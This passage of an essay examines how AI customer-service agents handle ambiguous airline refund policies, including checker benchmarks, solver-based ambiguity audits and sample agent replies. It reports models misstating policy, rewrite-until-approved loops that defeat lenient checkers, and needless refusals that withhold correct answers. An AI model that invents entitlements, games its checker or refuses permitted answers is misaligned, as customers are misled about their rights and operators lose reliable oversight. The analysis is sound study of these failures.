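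A solver can miss a vague term completely, because the language model that translates the customer's message has to interpret the term before the solver runs. For example, the model has to decide whether a foster father is a parent. If the redundant translations disagree, the question goes back as ambiguous. If they all choose "parent", the solver will prove that the reduced fare applies, even though nobody with authority decided that a foster father counts as a parent.

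Retrieval is prone to a different error, because a search usually returns the closest passages even when none of them answers the question. If a passenger wants to give a ticket to a sister, the search might return "Passengers can correct a misspelled name free of charge." A model trained to be helpful could present this as permission to replace one name with another. A strict grounding check should reject that answer, since correcting a name isn't the same as changing the traveller, but a check that looks for similar wording might accept it.

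A trained agent can ask a question, decline to answer or pass the customer to a colleague if its training rewarded these responses, as T-Tech's training did for honest refusals. The agent also has to choose the right response. For example, asking the passenger more about the foster father would only waste time. Escalation is not yet dependable either, since the agents in PersonaChatBench often failed to complete cases that required it.

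### Fourteen questions without an answer

An and colleagues' benchmark includes a small direct test, made up of 14 questions that human annotators had decided the document didn't answer. In the revision experiment, Claude Sonnet 3.7 rewrote each rejected answer up to ten times using a checker's feedback, and the same checker judged the result. The researchers counted any approved answer to these 14 questions as an error.

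| Checker | All answers approved after revision (%) | Unanswerable questions with an approved answer |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's checker | 23.6 | 1 of 14 |
| Panel of three model judges | 77.6 | 9 of 14 |
| Single model judge, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 99.8 | 14 of 14 |
| FACTS Grounding, by text span | 100.0 | 14 of 14 |
| FACTS Grounding, JSON format | 99.6 | 14 of 14 |

Amazon's checker did best by a wide margin, but this may be because it approved less than a quarter of all answers (middle column). At that rate, it would have approved answers to only about three of the 14 unanswerable questions even if it couldn't recognise them. The panel, at its own rate, would have approved about 11. With so few questions, the difference between those numbers and the actual results could be chance. The test therefore shows that Amazon's checker is cautious, but gives only weak evidence that it can recognise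 when the rules don't settle a question.

The evidence against the bottom three is stronger. After ten rounds of revision they approved practically everything, so their approval no longer helped separate good answers from bad ones. A company that lets a model rewrite an answer until a lenient checker accepts it will get an accepted answer to almost any question, including questions the policy doesn't cover.

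The count may overstate the errors. If a revised answer admitted that the document didn't cover the question, approving it would have been correct, but the test would still have counted the approval as an error. A better test would score those answers separately.

### Finding unclear rules before customers do

A company can look for ambiguity in its rules before anyone asks about them. Hall and Eiers (2026) did this in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate each of 64 safety requirements for a kidney dialysis machine into logic five times, at a setting that encourages varied output. For every pair of translations of a requirement, a solver searched for a situation that one allowed and the other ruled out. If it found such a situation, the system flagged the requirement as ambiguous.

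It flagged 12 of the 64 (19 percent). Two requirements set limits for detecting air at flow rates of "0 to 200 mL/min" and "200 to 400 mL/min", so it is unclear which limit applies at exactly 200. The solver returned 200 as the value where the translations disagreed. A specific value is much more useful to a reviewer than a general warning that the text is unclear.

The method would probably have caught Ryanair's unclear clause about bereavement, if some translations had included a death on the day of travel and others hadn't. It might have missed the clause about delays. If a model translated that clause alone, every translation could omit the condition about not travelling, because that condition appears only in other parts of the policy. The method would also miss gaps in the policy, because the model can't translate a rule that isn't there.

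Hall and Eiers then had the model use the solver's examples to rewrite each flagged requirement until all five translations agreed. All 12 rewrites succeeded, and the system showed them to a person for review. Rewriting before review is risky for a refund policy. If the model changes "before the day of travel" to "on or before the day of travel", it removes the ambiguity by creating an entitlement, and a busy reviewer may accept the clearer sentence. Agreement among the translations shows only that the model translates the new wording consistently, not that the wording matches what the company intended. It would be safer to show the reviewer the original sentence and the disputed case first, and ask for a decision.

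Policy-as-Logic also produced evidence of ambiguity. For 94 of the 300 airline questions, Nair and colleagues' solver returned more than one possible outcome: two for 64 questions and three for the other 30. This happened because the rule about which bags travel free was unwritten. Their instruction to choose the cheapest outcome reduced each set to a single price, so a customer would not have known that the policy allowed more than one. The airline could instead have its software report every case with several outcomes until staff confirm how they charge.

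### Needless refusal

An agent can avoid inventing rules by declining every question, so a test that counts invented rules also needs to count needless refusals. Amazon's checker, for example, withheld most of the correct answers in its tests, even on Ryanair's vetted policy. Passing those answers to staff helps only if staff are available and the customer waits.

What the agent tells the customer in the meantime also matters. If it says "our policy doesn't cover this" whenever its checker fails, rather than "I couldn't confirm the answer," it will tell some passengers that the policy doesn't provide for a refund when it does. They may then give up an entitlement, just as they would after an invented restriction. Software can prevent this by letting the agent say the policy doesn't cover something only after a person, or a check of the whole policy, has confirmed the gap.

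A fair test would mix questions the policy answers with questions it leaves open, and score the two groups separately. An agent that escalates everything would get a perfect score on the open questions and zero on the others, which a combined score could hide.

### Report the gap or interpret the rule?

Once an agent knows that a question is open, it could report the gap and pass the question on. It could also explain which reading seems more likely and label that as an interpretation.

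The argument for only reporting starts from Hart's point that resolving a doubtful case is a choice. The airline's staff have the authority to make that choice, but its chatbot usually doesn't. A language model can also write a persuasive argument for either reading of the delay clause, so two passengers on the same flight might get opposite interpretations depending on how they asked. A label may not prevent harm, because a customer who reads "you probably qualify" may buy a ticket because of it. It may not protect the company either, since Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's answer even though the correct policy was one click away.

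Those who favour interpretation can reply that if an agent says only that the policy doesn't cover a case, the customer is left to guess. Someone whose father died this morning has to decide today whether to fly, and that answer is little help. Many people will take it as a refusal and never make the claim. An interpretation can also be reasoned without being certain, as Hart accepted, and a customer who sees the reasons can judge their strength.

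Much depends on whom the agent represents. A company's own agent should normally report the gap and escalate, because customers will reasonably treat its interpretation as the company's position. For the death on the day of travel, it could write:

> I'm sorry about your father. Our policy covers a death before the day of travel, but it's unclear whether it covers a death on the day itself. I can't decide that, so I've passed your request to the refunds team, who will tell you whether you can have a refund.

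Every sentence in this reply has to be true. If the agent added that the team would answer within 24 hours, or that waiting wouldn't affect the claim, it would need a source for those statements too.

An independent adviser, such as an agent that works for a consumer group, has more reason to interpret. It can't commit the airline to anything, and its users come to it for an opinion. For the five-hour delay, it could write:

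> The policy doesn't settle this. The clause on delays offers a refund after five hours and doesn't require you to have stayed behind. Other clauses do, so the airline may argue that the condition applies here too. I think you have a reasonable claim, because the airline could have repeated the condition in this clause and didn't. This is my interpretation, and you can submit a claim for the airline to decide.

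If a customer needs to act quickly, a company's agent can also give the result under each reading of a rule instead of choosing one. It could tell Linda, the passenger with four bags to check, that her trip will cost $1,166 if the 54-pound backpack is one of her free bags and $1,236 if it isn't, and that staff will confirm which applies. She can then budget for the higher price. This works well when there are few readings and a solver can calculate each result, but it would be little use for a clause about "exceptional circumstances".

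If the same question keeps coming up, someone at the company should decide it and publish the answer. The agent can then state the new rule with a source, and the next passenger won't have to wait for staff.
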